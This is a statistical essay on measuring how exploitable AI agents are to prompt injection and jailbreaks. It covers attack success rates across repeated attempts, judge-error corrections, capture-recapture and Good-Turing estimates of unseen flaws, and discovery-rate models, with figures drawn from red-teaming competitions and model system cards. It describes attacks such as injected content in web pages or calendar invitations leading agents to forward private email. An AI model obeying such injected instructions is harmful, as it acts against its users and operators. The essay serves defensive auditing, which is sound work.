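In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked simulated agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with prizes worth $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that about 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, made an agent break its rules. The paper's own success rate, measured per user session, averages 12.7%. If we count forbidden behaviours instead, the rate is 100%, because participants got every model to show every one of them.

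The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. One attack was enough to produce between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all of them on most models. The success rate rises this quickly with the number of attacks partly because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked on some model.

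Later models did better on Gray Swan's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If p had been 0.047 for every target, a hundred attempts would have broken 99% of them. VentureBeat reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.6, when it was operating a graphical interface, of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. If p had been the same for every target, 24 attempts would have been enough to reach 99%.

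The clearest evidence that p varies between scenarios is in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The last column below shows how many scenarios we would expect to have at least one success if p were the same in all of them. These tests used extended thinking and no added safeguards.

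| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | Expected with one shared p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

The computer-use test consisted of 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. All 15 successes came from one scenario, so p was about 7.5% there.

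Variation between scenarios also weakens the evidence from a test in which no attack succeeds. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would put the average p below 0.23%. But if a few scenarios always break and the rest never do, ten attempts on a scenario provide no more information than one. The safe upper limit on the average p is therefore 2.3%, based on the 129 scenarios, provided they are a random sample of the scenarios of interest.

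A safeguard can greatly reduce p without changing prevalence at a high budget. In September, Anthropic reported tests of Opus 5 against a stronger automated attacker, which succeeded in 91% of attempts. A filter that inspects incoming content for injections reduced this to 18%, which would help a great deal against an attacker with one try, but with 200 attempts the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios.

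None of these curves is the P(k) of deployed agents. Anthropic ran many scenarios, each a task with a particular attacker's goal, on the same model. The results show how much p can vary with the task, but deployed agents also differ in their models, permissions and filters.

### Beyond the largest budget tested

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than the auditor did. Extending the curve to that many attempts requires an assumption about targets with a very small p, which the audit has measured least accurately.

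Two different populations of targets can fit the three figures for Opus 4.5 almost equally well. Suppose 63% of targets have p = 0.075 and the rest are immune. One, ten and a hundred attempts would then break 4.7%, 34% and 63% of the targets, almost exactly as reported. The predictions are practically identical if 62% have p = 0.076 and the remaining 38% have p = 0.0003. However, 10,000 attempts would still break only 63% of the first population, compared with 98% of the second.

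*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the curve depends on these hard targets. The chance that any one target survives k attempts falls exponentially with k, but the share of survivors averaged over many targets can fall much more slowly, as a power law proportional to k^−b. The paper proves that this happens when the density of targets near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. For a Beta distribution, b equals α. With α = 0.5, halving the number of survivors takes four times as many attempts.

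In data from repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful requests, the success rate on each request rose with the number of attempts as the exponential formula predicts, while the averages across requests for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models followed power laws. Llama 3 8B's average did not, because every request eventually worked on it, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

An auditor can use this to forecast by fitting a distribution to the observed success rates, treating each target with no successes in n attempts as having a p somewhere below 1/n, and then calculating P(k) from it. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the success curve. But the estimate of how many unbroken targets are nearly immune depends on the distribution's shape near p = 0, which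 the data can't confirm.

The exponent may also depend on the type of attack. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that adding a prompt injection can make success grow exponentially rather than polynomially. A forecast based on plain requests could then be far too low for an attacker who uses injections.

While Schaeffer and colleagues studied variation between targets, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied variation between queries to one model. They used a test of only 100 to 1,000 queries to predict whether any of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would produce a forbidden output. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they transformed the ten highest values, fitted a line to them and extended it.

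In the simplest version of their rule, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the most dangerous query by a constant. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.01. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 0.05 and the worst in 100,000 about 0.13.

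Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can be enough for a developer to judge whether a failure is likely at the scale of deployment.

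Most of these tests used the model's probabilities for a specific answer, which an outside auditor often can't see. In a smaller test that estimated p by repeatedly sampling replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's p would exceed 0.5. All the tests drew the later queries from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies, so the forecasts are probably too low for them.

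### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Giving attacks different numbers of attempts violates the first condition. In one of the paper's examples, a new attack was reported to succeed 89% of the time and an older one 31% on the same model. The older attack had one reply per request in which to succeed, and the new one had 392. With 392 replies, even an attack that succeeds on each reply with probability p = 0.01 works at least once 98% of the time.

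They also sent each of 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study that allowed a similar number of attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge. Much of an attack's measured success can therefore come from the number of attempts.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues made the model's replies more random. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest randomness settings, but the rate for 49 attempts rose. For more of the requests, p had risen from almost zero to a slightly higher value, which barely changes the success rate for one attempt but greatly increases it for 49.

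Two tests under the same model name may also cover different systems. The same automated attacker broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios in July and 27 in September. For the September test, Anthropic had switched on classifiers that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of them. The September figure is closer to what users experience, while the July figure better measures the model itself.

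The measured rate also depends on which attacks are used. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after the company added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, though the switch to classifiers may have contributed. The benchmark came from a competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026). Models attacked in such competitions tend to score worse on the resulting benchmarks because some of the attacks are tailored to them, and Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison.

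### When the judge is wrong

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded. This judge is often another language model, and its mistakes affect the result even when the attacks and budget are the same. If a share P of agents is exploitable, and the audit has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the expected share of agents it flags is

q = Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P)

The first term is the exploitable agents the test catches, and the second is the false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same equation for individual replies. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of replies correctly on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 on the first system and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second.

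A judge's error rate can differ between agents. In one study, two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. An auditor therefore needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of agent.

Solving the equation for P gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

P = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

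Suppose an audit flags 40% of agents, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. Then the share of agents that are exploitable is P = 0.35 / 0.55, or 64%. This is higher than 40% because the audit missed many more agents than it wrongly flagged.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the auditor tested 200 agents chosen at random, the 95% margin of error on the 40% is about 7 percentage points, and dividing by 0.55 increases it to 12. The wider margin assumes we know the sensitivity exactly. The corrected prevalence would be 41% with a sensitivity of 0.9, 78% with 0.5, and 100% with 0.4.

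False alarms matter most when few agents are exploitable. An audit with a specificity of 0.95 should flag 5% of agents even if all are safe. If it flags only 3%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which means the data are compatible with a prevalence of zero or the specificity is higher than the auditor thought.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success in 0.5% of failed attempts. After 200 failed attempts on a safe agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. If one reported success is enough to flag an agent, the audit's specificity falls to 37%.

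Re-judging reported successes removes many of these false alarms. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a panel of three models re-judged every apparent success. Because the panel reviewed only those, it couldn't recover successes that the first judge missed. In the 2025 competition, by contrast, automated judges decided first and human experts could review appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal when a judge rejected a genuine success, but not when it accepted a false one.

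Checking what the agent did is better, where possible, than interpreting what it wrote. In Anthropic's browsing test, a program inside the test environment checks whether the injection succeeded. This works for goals that leave a definite trace, such as a sent email, but such a check is harder to write for a misleading summary.

### Measuring what an audit misses

The sensitivity in the Rogan-Gladen formula is the probability that the whole audit flags an exploitable agent. For that to happen, the auditor has to try an attack that can work on the agent, the attack has to succeed within the budget, and the judge has to mark the attack as successful. If the chances of these are 0.75, 0.9 and 0.9, the sensitivity is about 0.6.

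Auditors can estimate the second chance from repeated attempts and the third from hand-labelled replies. They can't measure the first directly, because that would require a list of agents exploitable only through attacks the auditors don't know. Overlap between the findings of several auditors gives some indirect evidence of it.

A better attacker can later reveal how much an earlier one missed. Gray Swan's older automated attacker broke Claude Sonnet 5 in 7 of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The stronger version broke it in 36 with the same number of attempts. Relative to an attacker as capable as the new one, the older attacker's sensitivity was at most 7 / 36, or 19%. Nothing in the first result indicated this. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on these 40 scenarios, so real attackers, who don't know their target in advance, may do worse than either.

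An organiser can partly measure the auditors' sensitivity by building agents with known flaws and mixing them with the agents under audit, without telling the auditors which are which. If the auditors find the planted flaw in 24 of 40 such agents, the estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.74. If they also flag 40% of the agents under audit and the specificity is 0.95, the corrected prevalence ranges from 51% to 88% across that interval, before allowing for sampling error in the 40%.

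The organiser can measure specificity by planting agents that can't take the forbidden action. An agent with no access to email cannot forward anyone's messages, so any report that it did is a false alarm. Planted secrets, like those in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, help for a similar reason, because a model is very unlikely to guess a long, random secret.

But the organiser can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of. If auditors find 60% of the planted flaws because these resemble published examples, they may find a much smaller share of the real ones. A sensitivity of 0.4 for real flaws would raise the corrected prevalence from 64% to 100%. The sensitivity could also be higher than 0.6 if the planted flaws are unusually obscure, or if real agents tend to have several flaws each, giving auditors more chances to find one. If there is good reason to think the planted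 agents are at least as easy to catch as the real ones, then, apart from sampling error, 0.6 is an upper limit on the sensitivity and 64% is a lower limit on the prevalence.

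## Estimating the flaws that no auditor found

Planted flaws show how well auditors find the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of. To learn about other kinds, analysts can apply capture-recapture to what several auditors found in the same agent. The method then estimates the number of flaws instead of the number of agents, and each auditor's findings serve as one list.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an agent, another finds 15, and 10 are in common. The two-list formula gives

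20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws

The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain unseen. Chapman's version of the estimate gives a total of 29.5 flaws, with a 95% interval of 23 to 36. Since 25 are already known, that interval corresponds to between zero and 11 unseen flaws.

### What software inspectors learned

Software engineers have used this method for decades. In an inspection, several people separately read a design or requirements document and list its defects, and a manager then decides whether to pay for another round. The idea of estimating defects from known ones goes back further, to 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting defects and counting how many the testers found. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which is also the main worry about planting flawed agents in an audit.

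*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction to inspections to 1992, when Eick and colleagues published *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*. Eick's group had no document with a known number of defects to check their estimates against, so they asked the inspectors, who thought the estimates seemed plausible.

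Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested capture-recapture estimates against known defect counts in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected four requirements documents over two rounds. One of these, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, contained 29 defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the estimate from each group's findings with the true number of defects.

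The estimates were usually too low, especially for small groups of inspectors. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use. With three, even the best method, the jackknife, had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. The underestimates may have been larger than measured, because the "known" defects in the two NASA documents were those found later in development, and there may have been others.

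Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife. In its simplest form, with t inspectors, it estimates the total as

S + f1 × (t − 1) / t

where S is the number of different defects seen and f1 is the number that exactly one inspector found. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most later evaluations also favoured the jackknife, but that there was little experience of using any of these methods in practice.

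In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed using the method on security vulnerabilities to learn whether they are sparse, so that each fix makes software noticeably safer, or so dense that one more fix hardly matters. He suggested commissioning at least three independent penetration tests of the same target. The inspection results suggest that four would be a better minimum.

### Flaws that are hard to find

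As with lists of agents, the estimates come out low mainly because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Two independent auditors would each find about 50 flaws, with 41 in common, so the estimate would be 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they would have found 59 different flaws and missed 41, but the estimate implies that they missed only two.

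In the 1980s, the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound that allows for these differences:

total ≥ S + f1² / (2 × f2)

Here f2 is the number of flaws that exactly two auditors found. To see where the bound comes from, suppose that auditors find a particular flaw λ times on average, and that the number of finds follows a Poisson distribution. The chances of zero, one and two finds are then e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ / 2. Adding these up over all the flaws gives the expected values of f0 (the number of unseen flaws), f1 and f2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that these satisfy

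f1² ≤ f0 × 2 × f2

and dividing by 2 × f2 gives the bound on f0. The two sides are equal if every flaw is equally easy to find.

The Poisson distribution is a poor approximation when there are few auditors, so analysts multiply the added term by (t − 1) / t. With two teams, this correction halves the term. In the first example, f1 is 15 and f2 is 10, so Chao's formula gives 11 unseen flaws without the correction and 5.6 with it. The corrected figure is close to the earlier estimate of five.

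More auditors make the bound much more useful. Five auditors of the agent with 100 flaws would find about 70 of them, including about 16 that only one auditor found and four that exactly two found. The corrected bound is then about 97. But if the 50 hard flaws need an attack that none of the five auditors knows, they will find each of the 50 easy flaws several times and the bound will be 50, which is still a valid lower bound but misses half the flaws.

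The bound applies to expected counts, so an estimate from a single audit can be far from it when f2 is small. Briand and colleagues found that Chao's estimators had the smallest typical errors but occasionally produced extreme overestimates. With five inspectors, one of the estimators failed about 5% of the time because no defect was found by exactly two of them, which makes f2 zero. A common substitute for the added term is f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)), which avoids dividing by zero.

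### The chance that the next finding is new

An auditor deciding whether to continue may care less about how many flaws are left than about how likely the next finding is to be new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing's estimate of this chance is

f1 / n

where n is the total number of finds, including repeats, and f1 now counts the flaws with exactly one find.

Suppose an auditor records 200 successful attacks on an agent and sorts them into 40 flaws, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. The chance that the next successful attack exploits a new flaw is about 12 / 200, or 6%. Chao's bound gives at least 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen flaws. Together they account for about 6% of successful attacks, so each accounts for about 0.5% or less on average.

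*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the typical error of the Good-Turing estimate, which is about 2.4 percentage points in this example. The formula assumes that the finds are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It doesn't require the number of possible flaws to be finite, which is an advantage for agents.

Marcel Böhme applied both estimates to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. His 2018 work treats software testing as species discovery. Each input is like an animal that an ecologist catches, and its species might be the part of the code it reaches or the bug it triggers. Chao's formula estimates how many species are still unseen, and Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next input belongs to a new species.

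If a test has found no bugs, its residual risk can't exceed the chance of seeing a new species, because the first input to trigger a bug would belong to a new species. An auditor of agents could apply this by recording every distinct behaviour, including harmless ones. If 10,000 attempts produced 20 behaviours that occurred only once, the next attempt would have about a 0.2% chance of producing a new behaviour, and at most that chance of producing a first exploit.

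Good-Turing estimation works for attempts drawn at random from a fixed source, but most good fuzzers adapt during the test. They save the inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises. Good-Turing relies on earlier inputs, generated when that chance was lower. Böhme and colleagues called this adaptive bias and showed in 2021 that it can make the usual estimators greatly understate the risk. An automated attacker that adapts after each failed injection creates the same problem.

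Human testers may bias the estimate in the other direction. Someone who has found a flaw usually moves on instead of finding it again, and a bug bounty normally pays only for the first report. Almost every flaw in the records then has one finder, which makes f1 large and f2 tiny even if hardly any flaws remain undiscovered. To avoid both problems, an auditor can set aside some of the budget for attacks drawn at random from a fixed collection, record every success, including repeats, and base the estimate on those attacks alone.

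### When the auditors are language models

Language models are cheap to rerun, so it is easy to collect many audits of the same software. Daishiro Hirashima's 2026 preprint on VSAT applies capture-recapture to language models' security audits of web applications. According to Theodoro, it treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate capture occasion.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how the lenses differ. If they are different instructions to one model, they will all tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. If each lens directs the model towards a different class of flaw, their findings may overlap very little even after they have found almost every flaw, which would make the estimate too high.

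When the audits are repeated runs of one model, they can measure the model's consistency rather than its coverage. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each, and compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk's conventional scanner. One configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort, matched the same 25 findings in all five runs. Since f1 is therefore zero, Chao's formula estimates that nothing is unseen, although the model missed 19 of the scanner's findings.

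The models also made 161 distinct reports that weren't among the scanner's findings, counting each configuration's reports separately. Eighty of these appeared in only one of the five runs and 24 in exactly two. The corrected formula gives about 107 unseen reports, but many of the 161 may be false alarms. If half of the 80 one-off reports are false and all 24 that appeared twice are real, the estimate drops to 27, because the formula squares the number of one-off reports.

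Agreement between runs does not reliably remove false alarms. In one project, all 25 runs reported a database attack on a function that only prints the query and returns nothing. In another, all 25 reported a similar attack that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed. Asking a model to check its own reports can also discard correct ones. In a study of 24 combinations of models and agent software, 680 of the 1,232 reports that models rejected on a second look were correct (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*).

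Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each combination twice on about 150 files from a production application whose flaws were not public, and merged reports that had the same root cause. GLM-5.3, which found the most security flaws across its two runs, averaged 121 per run and found 160 in total, so 82 were in both runs. The two-list formula gives at most

121² / 82 ≈ 179

But the 24 combinations together found 265 security flaws, so the estimate from GLM-5.3's two runs was at least 86 too low.

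The 48 runs together found 776 security flaws and ordinary bugs but missed another 65 that the study confirmed. Of the 776 findings, 219 were each found by only one model. Dividing 219 by the 24 combinations gives a Good-Turing-style estimate that one more combination of the same general kind would add about nine new findings.

Other experiments confirm that repeated runs are poor substitutes for separate auditors. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 known vulnerabilities. Runs of the same model on the same vulnerability gave more similar results than the model's overall strength and the vulnerability's difficulty would predict. Under the usual reading of the fitted parameter, the correlation is about 0.13, so ten runs provide about as much information as four or five independent ones. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same kind of correlation.

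Repeated runs are still useful for finding flaws. Cloudflare reports that one run of its audit tool finds only about half the bugs that several runs would, mostly the simpler ones. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that no flaws remain. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an audit that ended when its ninth round found nothing, and notes that this rule can stop an audit too early. If three flaws remain and each has an independent 20% chance of being found in a round, the chance of a clean round is 0.8³, or 51%.

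Models may also stop before listing every flaw. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) raises this possibility and proposes testing it by planting several flaws in clean code. In the largest project that Tal and colleagues used, a model found some representative flaws but didn't list the repeated ones. The estimate can still be accurate when runs stop early. If a file has nine flaws and two runs each picked three at random, they would share one on average, and the formula would give 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. But if both runs stop after the same three obvious flaws, it gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3.

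Treating all the runs of one model as a single auditor therefore makes sense. The other auditors should be as different as possible, for example a second model, a conventional scanner and a human team. Some dependence between auditors will remain, because models learn from much of the same public material and human testers read the same published attacks.

### When operators fix flaws between audits

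Operators often fix what one audit found before the next begins, so the two audits can't overlap. Ecologists have a method for this situation too, which they use when they remove the animals they catch. If two equally effective hunts catch n₁ and then n₂, the original population was about

n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Aggarwal and Singh apply this to invented audit results in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. If one human team finds 80 flaws and then another finds 60, the estimated total is 320. If an AI system finds 800 and then 720, the estimate is 8,000. They use the contrast to argue that vulnerabilities are dense.

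The formula is extremely sensitive to chance because it divides by a small difference. In the AI example, the difference of 80 has a 95% margin of error of about 76, so the total could be from about 4,000 to well over 100,000. In the human example, the margin of error is larger than the difference itself, so the data give no upper limit on the total.

The two audits must also be equally good at finding flaws, which is a strong assumption when methods are improving. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) describes a review of the whistleblowing platform GlobaLeaks that used language models and found 29 more confirmed vulnerabilities after six professional audits over 13 years, for about $3,140 in model fees. If a later audit finds more flaws than an earlier one, the formula gives a negative number. New code can have the same effect by adding flaws that didn't exist during the earlier audit.

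### Which findings count as the same flaw

All of these estimates depend on deciding when two auditors have found the same thing. This is fairly easy in ordinary code, where a flaw has a location. Tal and colleagues compared the type, file and line of each extra report. Successful prompt injections are harder to match because they have no line number. Two prompts that make an agent forward private email may differ in wording and language, and one may arrive in a web page and the other in a calendar invitation.

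The matching rule can change the estimate more than the choice of formula does. If analysts compare the two teams that found 20 and 15 flaws and accept a match only when the wording is nearly identical, they might recognise five matches instead of 10, which doubles the estimate to 60. If they group findings by broad technique, the teams' lists might shrink to eight and seven items with six in common, for an estimate of about nine. Matching by effect can pair findings that have different causes, as it did with the actions in Theodoro's agent logs.

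For developers, the most useful rule is probably to treat two attacks as the same flaw if one practical change would stop both. The number of flaws then approximates the number of repairs needed. But this count depends on which repairs the developer considers. Removing an agent's email tool stops every attack that sends email, while a filter for one phrase may stop only one prompt. Retraining the model may make hundreds of attacks less likely to work without completely stopping any.

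Another option is to count pairs of one route into the agent and one forbidden action. An agent that reads five kinds of content and could take eight forbidden actions has 40 possible pairs, such as "a calendar invitation makes it send an email". Two auditors can easily agree on whether they have found the same pair, and the total can't exceed 40. The disadvantage is that a pair remains open until the operator has blocked every prompt that exploits it.

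If each wording counts as a separate flaw, the number of flaws has no practical limit, because an attacker can always rephrase a prompt. Chao's bound will then tend to keep rising as testing continues. Good-Turing still works, because it estimates how often new wordings will succeed without requiring a count of how many exist. The bound can also keep rising when the definition of a flaw is sensible but the audit was too small, so analysts should look at what the new findings have in common before changing the definition.

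### How often others find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of the flaws one auditor found that another also finds independently. In the two-list formula it is m / n₁, so it also estimates the share of all flaws that the second auditor finds.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw in conventional software. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private collection of about 200 exploits for vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such vulnerabilities in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% have at least two independent discoverers within a year. The estimates probably differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of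 flaws. Owners of a private collection have good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas many people search popular browsers for bugs that pay a bounty.

Low rediscovery rates like these imply many unseen flaws. If the second team in the first example had found only three of the first team's 20 flaws (15%), the estimated total would have been 100 instead of 30.

Rediscovery rates between language models are much higher. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, at least two models found 227 of the 265 security flaws, or 86%. This isn't comparable with an annual rate, because the models examined the same files at the same commit and 24 combinations had a chance to find each flaw. The overlap still supports a view now common among people who handle vulnerability reports. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which one contributor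 was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw discovered with a language model, and another agreed.

None of these figures covers prompt injection in deployed agents. Rediscovery there may be even more common, because attackers and auditors copy published prompts. But high overlap that comes from copying doesn't mean few flaws remain, because copying isn't independent discovery.

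### From flaws back to exploitable agents

An agent is exploitable if it has even one flaw that the stated attacker can use. Suppose operators fix every known flaw, and the agents they run have U unseen flaws each on average. If those flaws are scattered at random, the share of agents with at least one is

1 − e^(−U)

If agents have an average of five unseen flaws each, 99% of them have at least one. With an average of half a flaw, the share is 39%. Reducing it to 5% would require an average of about one unseen flaw for every 20 agents. The share would be lower if the unseen flaws were concentrated in a few badly built agents.

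When no auditor finds a flaw in an agent, the values of S, f1 and f2 are all zero, and so is the estimated number of unseen flaws. A correction would matter most for such an agent, because auditors would report it as safe.

Comparing auditors across many agents avoids this problem. Suppose two teams independently attack the same 200 randomly chosen agents. One team breaks 60, the other breaks 50, and 40 are in both groups. Treating agents as the items again, we estimate that 60 × 50 / 40, or 75, agents are exploitable, of which the teams have found 70. The first team broke 40 of the second team's 50, so its estimated sensitivity is 80%. If there are no false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen correction can use this estimate, and auditors don't have to plant flaws to get it.

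The 80% is probably too high and the 75 too low, because agents that are hard for one team to break are usually hard for the other.

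## Forecasting discoveries from the pace of testing

Estimates based on overlap require at least two auditors. A single team that tests one agent for weeks can instead use its record of when it found each flaw, because discoveries usually slow down as the easy flaws run out. Reliability growth models use that record to forecast later discoveries. Software engineers developed these models in the 1970s and 1980s to forecast failures in ordinary programs, and security researchers later tried them on vulnerability reports.

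### Four curves and what they assume

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models in 1972. It assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of flaws, a, and that testers find each one independently at the same rate, b per hour. Developers fix every flaw as soon as it appears and add no new ones. After i discoveries, the rate of discovery is therefore

b × (a − i)

Each fix lowers the rate by the same amount, and the rate reaches zero when the last flaw is gone.

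Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model is a close relative that treats the number of discoveries as a Poisson count. After t hours, the expected number is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

This curve rises quickly, slows down and levels off at a, the expected total.

Musa and Okumoto dropped the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. In their 1984 model, each discovery lowers the rate by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, because testers find the easiest flaws first and fixing those makes the most difference. The expected number is

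m(t) = β₀ ln(1 + β₁t)

where β₀ and β₁ are constants estimated from the data. This curve keeps slowing down but never levels off. An unlimited supply of flaws, nearly all of them extremely hard to find, would produce the same curve.

Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), compared these models with one they had designed for published vulnerabilities. If Ω is the number found so far and B is the eventual total, the rate of discovery in their model is

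A × Ω × (B − Ω)

The last factor shrinks as the flaws run out. The factor Ω represents growing attention from researchers and attackers as a product gains users. Solving for Ω gives an S-shaped curve,

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

which starts slowly, is steepest when half the flaws are known, and levels off at B. Outsiders' reports about a newly launched agent might follow this pattern. A hired team that works at full strength from the first day would have less reason to.

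### One record, two forecasts

Suppose a team finds 30 distinct exploits in its first 100 hours and 15 more in the next 100. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the ratio between the two periods equals e^(−100b), so e^(−100b) is 0.5 and

a = 30 / (1 − 0.5) = 60

The team has found 45 exploits, so 15 remain. With two equal periods, this calculation matches the removal formula for successive audits, 30² / (30 − 15) = 60.

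The Musa-Okumoto model passes through the same two points if β₀ is 31.2 and β₁ is 0.0162, but its forecast is very different:

| Hours of testing | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 53 | 55 |
| 400 | 56 | 63 |
| 800 | 60 | 82 |
| 1,600 | 60 | 103 |

More testing would eventually show which model is closer, but another 100 hours probably wouldn't be enough. The models predict about 7.5 and 10 new exploits for that period, and a count of that size typically varies by about three by chance. By 800 hours, the forecasts are 22 exploits apart and the difference would be obvious, but the team would have done four times as much testing as it had when it needed the forecast.

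The estimate of 60 is as sensitive to chance as the removal formula's estimate. If testers had found 20 exploits instead of 15 in the second 100 hours, the Goel-Okumoto total would have been 90.

Alhazmi and Malaiya's results for Windows XP show the same problem in real data. Researchers had reported 88 vulnerabilities at a nearly constant pace. The S-curve gave an eventual total of about 108, and the Goel-Okumoto curve gave 5,629. Both passed the test of fit. The Goel-Okumoto total was also almost exactly 5,629 for Windows 95 and Red Hat Linux 6.2, so it is probably an artefact of the fitting procedure. Until discoveries start to slow down, the data contain very little information about the total.

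### The record in software security

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined whether years of finding and fixing vulnerabilities had noticeably depleted them in one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. Each release had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. Neither a straight line nor a Goel-Okumoto curve showed a significant decline in the discovery rate for any release, and the Goel-Okumoto fit failed completely for Windows NT. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate, which would make the projected number of vulnerabilities "effectively infinite".

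That is weak evidence that the rate was constant. Rescorla acknowledges that single programs have too few vulnerabilities to give the tests much power, so a real decline could have gone unnoticed. His database also recorded which versions each flaw affected, often incompletely, but not when the flaw entered the code.

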